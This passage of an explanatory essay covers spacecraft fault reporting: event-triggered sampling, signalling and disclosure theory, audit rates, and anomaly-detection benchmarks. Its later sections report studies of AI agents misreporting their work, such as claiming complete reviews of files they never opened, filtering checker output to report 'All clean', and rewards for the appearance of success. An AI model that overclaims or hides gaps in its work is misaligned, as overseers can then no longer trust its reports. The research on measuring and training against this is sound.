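With these figures, though, a spacecraft using the alarm-only scheme would transmit only about once in 41 weeks, while a weekly heartbeat would take 41 transmissions. A mission can combine the two, sending alarms at any time and a heartbeat just often enough to limit how long a dead transmitter can go unnoticed.

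### Why reporting on change can beat a fixed schedule

Control engineers have studied a similar choice, which they call event-triggered or event-based sampling. Such a system measures or acts when something has changed by a set amount, instead of at fixed times. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) analyzes both approaches in a case simple enough to solve exactly.

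They considered a quantity that wanders at random, as a satellite's pointing error might. Its variance, the average squared distance from zero, grows by one unit per unit of time until somebody corrects the quantity. On a fixed schedule, a correction returns the quantity to zero every h units of time, so the variance climbs from 0 to h between corrections and averages h/2.

In the event-triggered version, the controller corrects the error whenever it reaches a limit d in either direction. The error follows a random walk that takes d² units of time on average to reach the limit, so the two schemes make corrections equally often if h = d². The event-triggered error never exceeds d and is most often near zero. Its variance is d²/6, a third of the scheduled scheme's. The more usual kind of periodic controller, which holds a steady correction between samples, has a variance 3 + √3, or about 4.7,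 times that of the event-triggered scheme.

For example, suppose the variance of the error grows by 1 square degree per hour and corrections are limited to one every four hours on average. A fixed schedule leaves a typical error of √2, or 1.4 degrees. An event-triggered scheme that corrects whenever the error reaches 2 degrees leaves 0.8 degrees with the same number of corrections, because it never uses a correction on a tiny error, as a schedule sometimes does.

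The arithmetic also applies to monitoring, where nobody corrects the quantity and ground controllers keep the last value they received. The error is then the change since that report. If the link is reliable, ground controllers can infer from silence that the value is still within d of the last one.

This is a good argument for having the spacecraft decide when to report, but it depends on several conditions. The vehicle has to check the quantity much more often than it reports. By Åström and Bernhardsson's formula, checking a hundred times per average reporting interval raises the variance by only about 5%, so Deep Space 1's readings every second would have been ample. The vehicle also has to measure the right quantity correctly. In the model, the only thing that can go wrong is the error being observed, so coverage is effectively 100%.

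The model also has no lost messages. Suppose the link loses a share p of all reports and the spacecraft doesn't know which ones. Each loss leaves the ground with an extra error as large as one reporting interval produces. With equal reporting rates, the variances become

d² × [1/6 + p/(1 − p)] with event-triggered reports, and

d² × [1/2 + p/(1 − p)] with a fixed schedule.

The advantage of event-triggered reporting shrinks from a factor of 3 to about 2.5 when 5% of messages are lost, and to 1.3 when half are lost. It still gives the smaller error in every case, as long as the transmitter works. If the transmitter fails, silence misleads the ground just as it does with an alarm-only signal.

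A later paper, *On minimum-variance event-triggered control*, extends the 1999 finding to noisy measurements and limited control effort. It also proves that, for a single quantity of this kind, no other event-triggered controller with the same average rate can do better. In comparable systems with several interacting quantities, the improvement from event triggering is at most a factor of three.

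All these results concern random disturbances and average errors. *Event-triggered control cannot improve the ℓ₂ gain of h∞ optimal periodic control* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion in its title for the worst disturbance of a given total strength, if the event-triggered controller must also transmit less often. Mission planners who worry about rare and severe faults have some reason to care more about the worst case than about the average. Åström and Bernhardsson themselves claimed better performance only "for some simple systems" in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (2002).

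### When the reporter gains from a good report

An honest reporter's mistakes come from the checks it runs. Economists have studied what happens when the reporter benefits from a favorable report, starting with "cheap talk", meaning messages that take no money or effort to send and that nobody can verify.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows the true condition and a receiver who must respond to it. Both know that the sender would prefer a somewhat different response. Suppose a vehicle's condition runs from 0 (perfect health) to 100 (the worst state), and the sender always prefers the response that would suit a condition 5 points better than the real one.

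Under this conflict, the sender can't credibly report exact numbers but can credibly report broad categories. If the receiver believed exact numbers, the sender would report 5 points too few. The receiver would learn to add 5, the sender would then take off 10, and the numbers would lose their meaning. With broad categories, a sender who moved a vehicle into the next better category would get a response much weaker than the sender wants. Crawford and Sobel prove that the sender in effect reports only which interval the condition lies in, and that reports can be more informative when the sender's and receiver's interests are closer. Their proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, confirming the theorem.

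Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, restate the results with numbers for the case in which every condition is equally likely and both sides' losses grow with the square of the error. A system with j messages can work only if the conflict is smaller than

1 / [2j(j − 1)]

of the whole range. On the 100-point scale, two messages allow a conflict of up to 25 points, three up to 8.3, four up to 4.2 and seven up to 1.2. With more than 25 points of conflict, the receiver can learn nothing from any message.

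The 5-point conflict therefore allows only three distinct messages, even if the radio could send seven. They divide the scale at about 53 and 87, so the message for the best conditions covers more than half of all conditions, while the message for the worst covers only the last 13 points. The receiver's typical error is 12.6 points after hearing one of these messages, compared with 28.9 points without any message and 9.6 with an honest sender who uses three equal categories. *Truthful AI Advisors*, a 2026 benchmark, applies the same limit to AI systems that give advice. It treats the use of substantially more categories than the limit allows as a sign that an adviser is revealing more than its interests would lead it to.

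*Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (2015) shows a similar result for communication systems. A sender with a fixed bias always ends up reporting in categories, even when some conditions are more likely than others. Deep Space 1's four tones were coarse for a different reason, since a weak link needs few frequencies. A stronger transmitter would fix that, but coarseness caused by conflicting interests would remain unless those interests moved closer together.

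*Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) adds a first step to the model, in which the sender chooses, at a cost, what to learn. This brings the model closer to onboard checks, where people choose which faults the software will look for. If they leave out a fault, it can go missing from every later report even though none of the reports is false.

### Silence from a sender who can't lie

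An onboard summary differs from cheap talk because it contains actual readings. If the software can leave readings out but can't falsify them, disclosure theory applies. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both showed in 1981 that such a sender reveals everything under ideal conditions.

The company with the best product will prove its quality. Buyers then conclude that a silent company's product is not the best, so the company with the second-best product does better to prove its quality too. The same reasoning applies to each company in turn, until only the one with the worst product has nothing to gain by speaking. A wary reader of telemetry could likewise treat every missing reading as the worst possible value.

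This works only if the reader knows that the sender has the information and can reveal it for free. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it fails if the sender may have nothing to disclose and can't prove that it has nothing. A missing reading can then be innocent, so a sender with bad news can withhold it and look like one with nothing to report.

A small number of innocent gaps can hide a surprising amount. Suppose a battery's condition is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, with 100 the best, and that a share p of readings goes missing for harmless reasons. A sender who wants the reader's estimate to be as high as possible will withhold every value below

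100 × √p / (1 + √p).

At this value, a reader who allows for withholding makes the same estimate from a missing reading as from the reading itself. If 4% of readings go missing by accident, the sender can withhold everything below 16.7. A fifth of all readings are then missing, and four out of five gaps conceal a bad one. Even if only 1% go missing by accident, the sender can withhold everything below 9.1.

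Transmission costs have a similar effect. If proving the battery's condition costs the sender the equivalent of 5 points, the sender won't report any condition below 10, because the benefit no longer covers the cost. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that a cost must be large enough to matter. For instance, if the battery could only be perfect or dead, a cost of 5 points would not stop a sender with a perfect battery from proving it.

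A sender can also hide the age of its data. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models a sender whose observation is exact but may be out of date. Under the paper's assumptions, any cost of certifying the observation's age prevents full disclosure, and senders with fresh data certify its age while those with stale data stay silent. An operator who receives an undated "all systems normal" should therefore suspect that the reading is old.

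### How often to audit

Operators can also check what a vehicle reports. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analyzed two parties who agree in advance on payments that depend on one party's income. Only that party knows the income, unless the pair pays for a check that reveals it without error. If the checks follow a fixed rule, the best agreement treats reports roughly as insurers treat claims. It verifies only low incomes, the ones a person would falsely claim in order to pay less.

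Townsend shows that random checks can remove the incentive to lie even when the parties check somewhat less than every time, which saves part of the cost. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png found in 1989 that, in very general circumstances, the optimal policy is to audit some reports at random and reward people whose audits show they told the truth.

The required audit rate follows from a short calculation. Suppose a false good report brings the sender a gain g if nobody checks it. If an audit exposes it, the sender loses the gain and pays a penalty L. With an audit probability a, a false report brings on average

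(1 − a) × g − a × L.

An honest report brings zero, so lying doesn't pay if a × (g + L) is at least g, which means

a ≥ g / (g + L).

If a false "nominal" saves the staff four hours of work and exposure leaves them 36 hours worse off, auditing one report in ten is enough. For weekly reports, that is about five audits a year. If exposure left them 396 hours worse off, auditing one report in a hundred would be enough. Townsend also noted that checks can become extremely rare if the penalty is severe enough, but with no checks at all, nothing discourages cheating.

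Audits have to cover the good reports. An alarm already leads to a telemetry pass, and a sender who wants to avoid work has no reason to fake an alarm. A mission that requests full data only after alarms therefore never audits the reports that such a sender would be tempted to falsify.

Errors in the audit raise the required audit rate. If an audit exposes only half of all false reports, the rate in the first example doubles to 20%. Severe penalties are also less attractive than the formula suggests when honest staff can send a wrong report by mistake. Those staff could protect themselves by tightening the alarm limits until almost everything triggers an alarm, giving the operators far too many false alarms.

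Antenna time limits the audits too. Giving each of 40 missions a 10% chance of an audit every week would take four audits a week. With only two, the chance would be 5%, and the penalty would have to be 19 times the gain instead of nine. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a related problem, in which an overseer can check only some of the people who report. Its solution combines targeted random audits with adjustments to what people receive for their reports.

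An overseer may find it hard to keep a promise to audit. Pollrich (2017) explains in *Mediated audits* that once a report is in, a costly audit may no longer be in the overseer's interest, because if the threat of an audit has worked, the report is honest and the audit will find nothing. It is also hard to tell whether an overseer who promised random audits is carrying them out. Mookherjee (1989) shows in *Delegation as Commitment* that a government can solve the problem for income tax by handing the audits to a manager with simple incentives of their own.

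For spacecraft this difficulty is smaller, because an honest report can still be wrong. With the earlier figures, an audit after 46 green weeks has about a 15% chance of finding a real fault. The audit costs $4,900, so it pays for itself if finding that fault would save more than about $32,000. The operators then have a reason to audit even if they trust the sender completely.

### A spacecraft has no motives, but its staff do

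An obvious objection is that none of these models of self-interest applies to a spacecraft. Its software compares numbers with limits, without any desire to look healthy or fear of a penalty.

People choose the alarm limits, and every alarm makes work for them. Deep Space 1's engineers had good technical reasons for changing their limits, and nothing suggests that they were hiding faults. Still, the people who investigate alarms have to deal with a false one the same week, while a missed fault may appear years later and become somebody else's problem. Their preference for fewer alarms can therefore influence the limits, even if nobody is dishonest.

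A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a healthy reading scatters around its normal value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and a fault raises it by 4 degrees. Faults again occur in 2% of weeks and a false alarm costs $4,900. If a missed fault costs M dollars, the alarm limit that minimizes the total cost is

2 + ¼ × ln[(0.98 × 4,900) / (0.02 × M)]

degrees above normal. For a missed fault that costs the mission $100,000, the best limit is 2.2 degrees. If the staff feel only a tenth of that loss, they will prefer 2.8 degrees. False alarms fall from 1.3% to 0.3% of healthy weeks, which looks like a success in any record of operations. The share of faults missed rises from about 4% to 11%, and that change is invisible until something breaks.

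So the objection holds for the software but doesn't fully account for the system. Even so, the economic models fit this situation only loosely. In cheap talk, the sender chooses a message after seeing the true condition, whereas engineers set alarm limits before a fault occurs, in a table their colleagues can read. They can't slant the report of a particular failure, as a person reporting it directly could, or as an AI agent can when it misreports its own work. Overseers can also restrict the choice in advance, for example by requiring staff to get approval for changing a limit beyond a narrow range. In Jain and Roy's model, capping the sender's discretion handles small conflicts well.

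The conflict of interest may be very small. On many missions, the people who tune the alarms also read the tones, and they want the spacecraft to survive. When interests are this close, the theory allows many distinct messages. Incentives are a greater concern when one group maintains the limits and another depends on the reports, or when managers judge a team by how few alarms it has.

The largest difference is in what the receiver knows. In the cheap-talk models, the receiver knows how biased the sender is and allows for it, so the messages are coarse but don't mislead on average. Nobody can allow for a fault that is missing from the list because no engineer thought of it, and this would be true even if everyone's interests were identical.

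The two problems also call for different audit schedules. Audits meant to counter self-interest have to be unpredictable, since staff who know that the audit comes every tenth week can relax for the other nine. The timing of a fault such as a failing battery doesn't depend on the audit schedule, so predictable audits do no harm there. A fixed audit every tenth week finds a lasting fault after five or six weeks on average, while random audits at the same average rate take ten. A mission that mainly fears hidden faults should therefore space its audits evenly, and one that also worries about how its staff tune the alarms can add a few at random.

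## Tests of learned systems that detect faults and report on their own work

The earlier calculations used an assumed coverage of 80% because no mission has published its own figure. Engineers can estimate something close to coverage by running a detector on old telemetry in which people have marked the faults. Most of these tests are of detectors that learn from data, as ELMER did on Deep Space 1.

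A system that recognizes a problem can still give a misleading account of it. Researchers have tested this separately, mostly on AI agents, language models that carry out a task by running commands and then report on their work.

### How engineers score a detector

*European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) publishes recordings from three anonymous missions and uses two of the missions for scoring. Detectors have to monitor 58 of the 76 channels in Mission 1 and 47 of the 100 in Mission 2.

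The European Space Agency's fault reports were too incomplete to label the anomalies, because engineers often don't report familiar ones. The team went through the recordings again, and detection algorithms found events that people had missed. Any fault that both people and algorithms missed is still labeled normal, so the benchmark can't measure how well a system detects entirely unknown faults.

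Two figures summarize a detector's performance. Precision (P) is the share of its alarms that match a marked event, and recall (R) is the share of marked events that it finds. Recall is the closer of the two to coverage. The benchmark combines them in one score:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R).

This formula gives precision more weight than recall. A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.78, while one with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9 scores 0.55.

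One alarm that lasts for the whole mission would score well, because it overlaps every event and contains no separate false alarm. ESA's benchmark prevents this by multiplying precision by the share of normal time in which the detector raises no alarm. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the same data but omits this correction, so its scores are not directly comparable with the benchmark's.

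ESA's engineers gave top priority to both finding anomalies and avoiding false alarms, because false alarms take a lot of work to investigate and discourage operators from using the system. They ranked the timing of an alarm much lower. These priorities make sense in a control room that receives full telemetry, where an engineer may still notice what the detector missed. If the detector selects a status tone, nobody else is looking at the data, and a missed fault can matter more than its weight in the score.

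The timing of an alarm also matters more on a spacecraft that records detail only around alarms. The benchmark's best detector for six of Mission 1's channels tended to raise the alarm too early. If an early alarm had started an episode like those on Deep Space 1, the detailed record could have ended before the fault began.

### Results on two ESA missions

That detector, Telemanom, predicts each channel's next values with a neural network and raises an alarm when the predictions are unusually far off. The version in the table below discards its weaker alarms. For comparison, the table includes a fixed limit, which raises an alarm when a reading is more than five standard deviations from its average.

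| Channels watched | Detector | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 6 channels | Telemanom | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 |
| | Fixed limit | 0.288 | 0.169 | 0.253 |
| Mission 1, all 58 | Telemanom | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 |
| | Fixed limit | 0.002 | 0.761 | 0.003 |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | Telemanom | 0.978 | 0.540 | 0.842 |
| | Fixed limit | 0.061 | 1.000 | 0.075 |
| Mission 2, all 47 | Telemanom | 0.058 | 0.964 | 0.071 |
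| | Fixed limit | 0.203 | 0.972 | 0.241 |

The learned detector did far better on a few selected channels, but both methods raised far too many false alarms when applied to all channels. The fixed limit was the best method tested on the whole of Mission 2.

A precision of 0.050 would be too low for a usable status tone. The published recalls for Mission 1 are consistent with Telemanom finding 80 of 92 events in the test period. If so, at that precision it would have raised about 1,500 false alarms in seven years, or about four a week. Both figures are approximate because the precision includes the correction for long alarms and ESA disguised the dates. If each false alarm had led to an extra eight-hour pass at Deep Space 1's prices, the passes would have cost about $78,000 every four weeks, more than four times what the tones were expected to save.

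The Mission 2 scores also overstate how well the detectors find faults. Of the mission's 644 marked events, only 31 are anomalies. The other 613 are unusual but harmless, such as planned maneuvers and resets, and the scores count finding them as a success. No algorithm accurately distinguished the nine anomalies in the test period from planned activity. Deep Space 1's summarizer had the same difficulty with turns for optical navigation.

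### A detector that flew on OPS-SAT

Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues (2024), in *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry*, report much better results. OPS-SAT was a small ESA satellite that carried experimental software from 2019 until it burned up in May 2024. Operations engineers and machine learning experts labeled 2,123 short pieces of its telemetry as normal or anomalous. The best of 30 detectors, a neural network trained on labeled examples, raised four false alarms and missed eight of the 113 anomalies in the test set, for a precision of 0.963 and a recall of 0.929.

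But a fifth of the pieces were anomalous, which is far more than a working satellite would normally produce. The network raised false alarms on 4 of 416 normal pieces, or about 1%. If only 1% of all pieces were anomalous, its precision would be

(0.01 × 0.929) / (0.01 × 0.929 + 0.99 × 0.0096) ≈ 0.49,

so about half of its alarms would be false. The task was also easier than monitoring a live satellite, because people had already cut out the interesting pieces. They then divided the pieces at random between training and testing, so the network could learn from data recorded after the events it had to detect. ESA's larger benchmark avoids this by training only on the first half of each mission.

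Detectors that learned without labels did much worse. The best of them by F-score had a precision of 0.985 but found only 57.5% of the anomalies. These results may be the more realistic comparison for a new spacecraft, which has no labeled faults to learn from.

A learned detector also ran on board OPS-SAT. KP Labs' *On-board anomaly detection from the OPS-SAT telemetry using deep learning* presents the work as addressing a research gap, because most earlier methods had been tested only on simulated data or data from other sources. The flight showed that such software can run on a satellite, but the benchmark's error rates come from ground tests on recorded data, so they don't show how often the detector was right in orbit.

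### Smaller and less noisy detectors

Recent detectors raise fewer false alarms, but they still miss many events. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) describes a detector that needs no labels and retrains every month on the data collected so far. On Mission 1 its precision was 0.852 and its recall 0.408, for a combined score of 0.700. About one in seven alarms was false, which a small team could handle, but the detector missed 59% of the events. On Mission 2 its precision was 0.721 and its recall 0.621, for a combined score of 0.698.

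Monthly retraining suits a spacecraft that slowly cools or ages. But as with ELMER, retraining on data that contain a fault can teach the detector to ignore that fault.

Memory limited ELMER to ten channels, and newer detectors also have to fit small onboard computers. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) tests detectors meant for such hardware using the ESA benchmark's main score. The scoring rules count an event as detected if even one alarm point overlaps it, and they also accept a slightly early alarm. A high score therefore shows that a detector raised an alarm at about the right time, but not that it would have recorded the whole event.

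In *Hera AI FDIR*, Málek (2025) proposes a learned detector for Hera, ESA's asteroid mission, because fixed limits can miss a new kind of fault whose readings stay in the normal range. The slides describe a demonstration on the LEON3, a spacecraft processor, in which the network needed only 15.78 kilobytes of working memory. Engineers still had to reorder the network's bytes to suit the processor, a step worth testing carefully given Deep Space 1's trouble with signed numbers.

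### Language models that read spacecraft records

A language model could in principle replace Deep Space 1's fixed summary with a few sentences on what has changed. No published study appears to have measured omissions or fabrications in such telemetry summaries, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026) tested models on questions about mission documents. One passage listed the organizations that had requested and funded a study, then those that had supported it. When asked who had supported the study, the model named the first group instead of the second. In other cases it treated a passage as irrelevant because the passage did not repeat the mission's name. A summary could omit relevant information in the same way even if every statement in it were true.

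*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) describes separate checks for content that language models invent and content they omit. Before launch, engineers shake each satellite and reduce the shaking at frequencies that could damage it. In the study, language models read the test records and filled in the settings for the program that makes those reductions. Software then checked their output in six ways, including searching the original record for each quotation, which exposes invented content, and comparing the output of independent models, which can expose omissions. After these checks, all 20 model configurations led to the same decisions as the correct settings.

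This result is encouraging, but the task was narrow and had a known right answer. A telemetry summary has no single correct version, and two models may leave out the same reading because both classify it as routine. The quotation check also needs the original record, so on a distant vehicle it would have to run on board, since the ground receives only the summary.

Agents can also submit work that looks finished but has no content. *AstroAgentBench* (2026) gave agents space mission planning tasks. In 22 of 175 runs, the official checker rejected the result, typically because the agent had invented data fields or broken the required format. In another 16, the plan passed the check but scored zero. Some agents also trusted checking programs they wrote over the official one. This resembles a spacecraft judging its own health when nothing outside it can correct the judgment.

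### Agents' reports compared with their logs

Researchers can check an AI agent's report against its log, which records every command it ran and every result it received. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues gave agents five tasks, such as auditing security or checking mathematical proofs, that each required reviewing a set of files. Every set was small enough for the model to read in full, and the instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

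The researchers tested twelve models, generally with 20 runs per task, for a total of 1,140 runs. Software counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file had appeared in the agent's results. Another language model then compared the final report with the list of unopened files. The team had also planted defects in the files:

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
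|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents left files unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports from those runs were misleading. Only 152 reports admitted a gap. Of the other 988, 63% came from incomplete reviews, so a reader who assumed that a report with no admitted gap reflected a complete review would be wrong more often than not.

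The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but a reader of their reports would know to look further. Similarly, a spacecraft that reports "three channels not checked" is more useful than one that sends "nominal" after skipping the same three, even though both may have missed the same fault.

The results also help separate recognition from reporting. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the evidence for it, compared with 1.8% when they had not. Most of the missed defects that nobody could have known about from the log were therefore missed because the agent had not seen all the evidence. The agent's claim of a complete review was a separate error, and was false according to its own log.

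These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require unusually thorough reading. They warn against applying the rates to all agent tasks. But their test for whether an agent had opened a file was very lenient, and nothing in the instructions encouraged the agents to hide a gap.

In another 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited helper agents. Helpers increased the share of complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap. Developers have noticed similar behavior. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a published safety assessment, that the model can pass on helpers' claims without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned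 behaviors it found in coding work.

### False claims in everyday use

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied 435 reports that agents had given to software developers in real conversations. One researcher compared each report with the log that preceded it, and another verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%).

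Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent filtered a checking program's output down to the line counting the checked files, then reported "All clean." A later check found an error. Another agent reported that a new version of a service was healthy, but the health check had examined the old version. A third tested a component with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally, but the component hung on the next real attempt.

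A system can make any of these mistakes without intending to deceive, and each has a close counterpart on a spacecraft. Onboard software can filter out the reading that matters, attach an old reading to a new report, or check a unit in conditions unlike those of its actual use.

Studies that start from users' complaints can't show how common inaccurate self-reports are. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 sessions but counted a problem only if the developer objected to it. Smyth and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of those problems. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) studied failures that users described, and 10.3% of them involved an agent misstating what it had done. Neither count includes false reports that users believed, just as a spacecraft's alarm history doesn't include faults that went undetected.

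Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker that compares each claim in a report with the log. Based on its published scores, 484 of the 2,356 claims in the test were unfaithful, and the checker caught 421 of them with 42 false alarms. Of the claims it accepted, 3.3% were unfaithful, compared with 20.5% of all claims. The simpler method of prompting the same language model to look for unfaithful claims, without further guidance, caught only about 289.

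### Training models to admit failures

One explanation for false claims is that training rewards the appearance of success. If the grader sees only the model's report, a convincing claim to have finished can earn the same reward as finishing. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed graders of this kind for false claims by an earlier model, o3.

OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after that change, yet their reports were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. The problem remains, but the training may have helped, since nobody has published the rate for the same models without it.

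In late 2025 OpenAI tried a more direct method, called confessions. The model answers, then writes a separate account of whether it behaved properly. Training rewards this account only for honesty, regardless of how well the model did the task. In terms of the audit models, this is meant to remove what the sender gains from a false good report. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the false-negative rate as low, meaning that the confessions seldom left out misbehavior the researchers knew about.

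Even a low miss rate leaves some misbehavior unreported, and the rate applies only to the kinds of misbehavior tested. A model also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. Confessions might therefore have helped with the unopened files, which were in the agent's own records, but they would help much less with a defect the agent had read but not recognized.

Honesty training can carry over to matters it did not cover. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. These models were later more likely to reveal hidden objectives when questioned, even when instructed to conceal them. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) trained models to describe habits they had picked up in earlier training. In some answers, the models named the general habit, such as giving false information, although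 the training data had contained only particular examples. Without the extra training, the models gave no correct reports.

*Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small add-on to the network that stays off while the model does its normal work, so training the reporter can't change how the model performs its task. The designers of Deep Space 1 took a similar precaution by keeping ELMER separate from fault protection.

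### What changes when the log stays on the vehicle

All these measurements of agents' honesty depend on a log that the researchers could read, but a distant vehicle's log may never reach anyone. At 10 bits per second, the rate New Horizons used in hibernation, a one-megabyte log would take more than nine days of continuous transmission. Yang and colleagues' checker could run on the vehicle, but controllers on the ground would then receive its verdict without the evidence.

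The published error rates also don't apply to a numerical detector that picks one of four tones. They come from agents that write free text after long tasks and whose training may have rewarded results that looked successful. The detector produces no prose to embellish, and nobody rewards it for appearing to have finished a task. A language model that writes telemetry summaries would be much more like the agents in these studies, particularly if its training included ratings from readers who could not see the data.

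Operators of a vehicle have one advantage, because they usually wrote its list of commands and so know what it was meant to do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares an agent's plan, log and report by sorting the steps in each into the same six types of action. Even without the log, a reader who has the plan can notice that the report omits a planned step, but this won't expose a false claim that the step took place.

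Some of the log's most useful content is also small. Smyth and colleagues used ordinary software to establish which files an agent had opened, without asking the agent. Similarly, a spacecraft could record which channels a learned summarizer had read. At one bit per channel, a record of 76 channels would take less than eight seconds to send at 10 bits per second. It would show whether a summary had covered only half the spacecraft, but not whether the summarizer had misread the data.

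### The case for and against a learned summarizer

The best argument for a learned summarizer is that many faults never cross a fixed limit. Kotowski and colleagues classified the marked events by whether any reading went outside the range seen in normal operation. In Mission 1, 83 of 196 events (42%) stayed inside that range on every channel, so limits set just outside it would have missed all 83. A detector that recognizes an unusual pattern could save the readings around it, whereas Deep Space 1's summarizer would have kept only its sparse snapshots.

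The argument is weaker for Mission 2, where only 9% of events stayed within the normal range. The false alarms on the full sets of channels weaken it further, because a summarizer that often flags normal readings fills the limited space with them.

The argument against learned detectors is that engineers can read a table of limits but can't easily read a neural network. If the limit for a battery is 30 degrees, anyone on the team can tell that the software will ignore a reading of 29. With a learned detector, they would have to test many combinations of readings to find out what it ignores, and retraining could change the answer.

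*On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) presents a way to explain the alarms of a neural network that monitors four reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a satellite. An explanation can help operators dismiss a false alarm or find the affected wheel. The method is least useful when the network misses a fault, the error that worries overseers most, because there is no alarm to explain.

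The objection is stronger if the learned detector replaces the fixed limits than if it runs alongside them. Suppose, as before, that the limits cover 80% of faults and that a learned detector catches half of the rest. Running both would reduce the chance of a hidden fault after 46 green weeks from 17% to about 9%. The limits would still catch everything they caught before, but there would be more false alarms. If engineers removed the limits to save memory or reduce those alarms, the spacecraft would lose protection against faults that the limits caught and the network did not.
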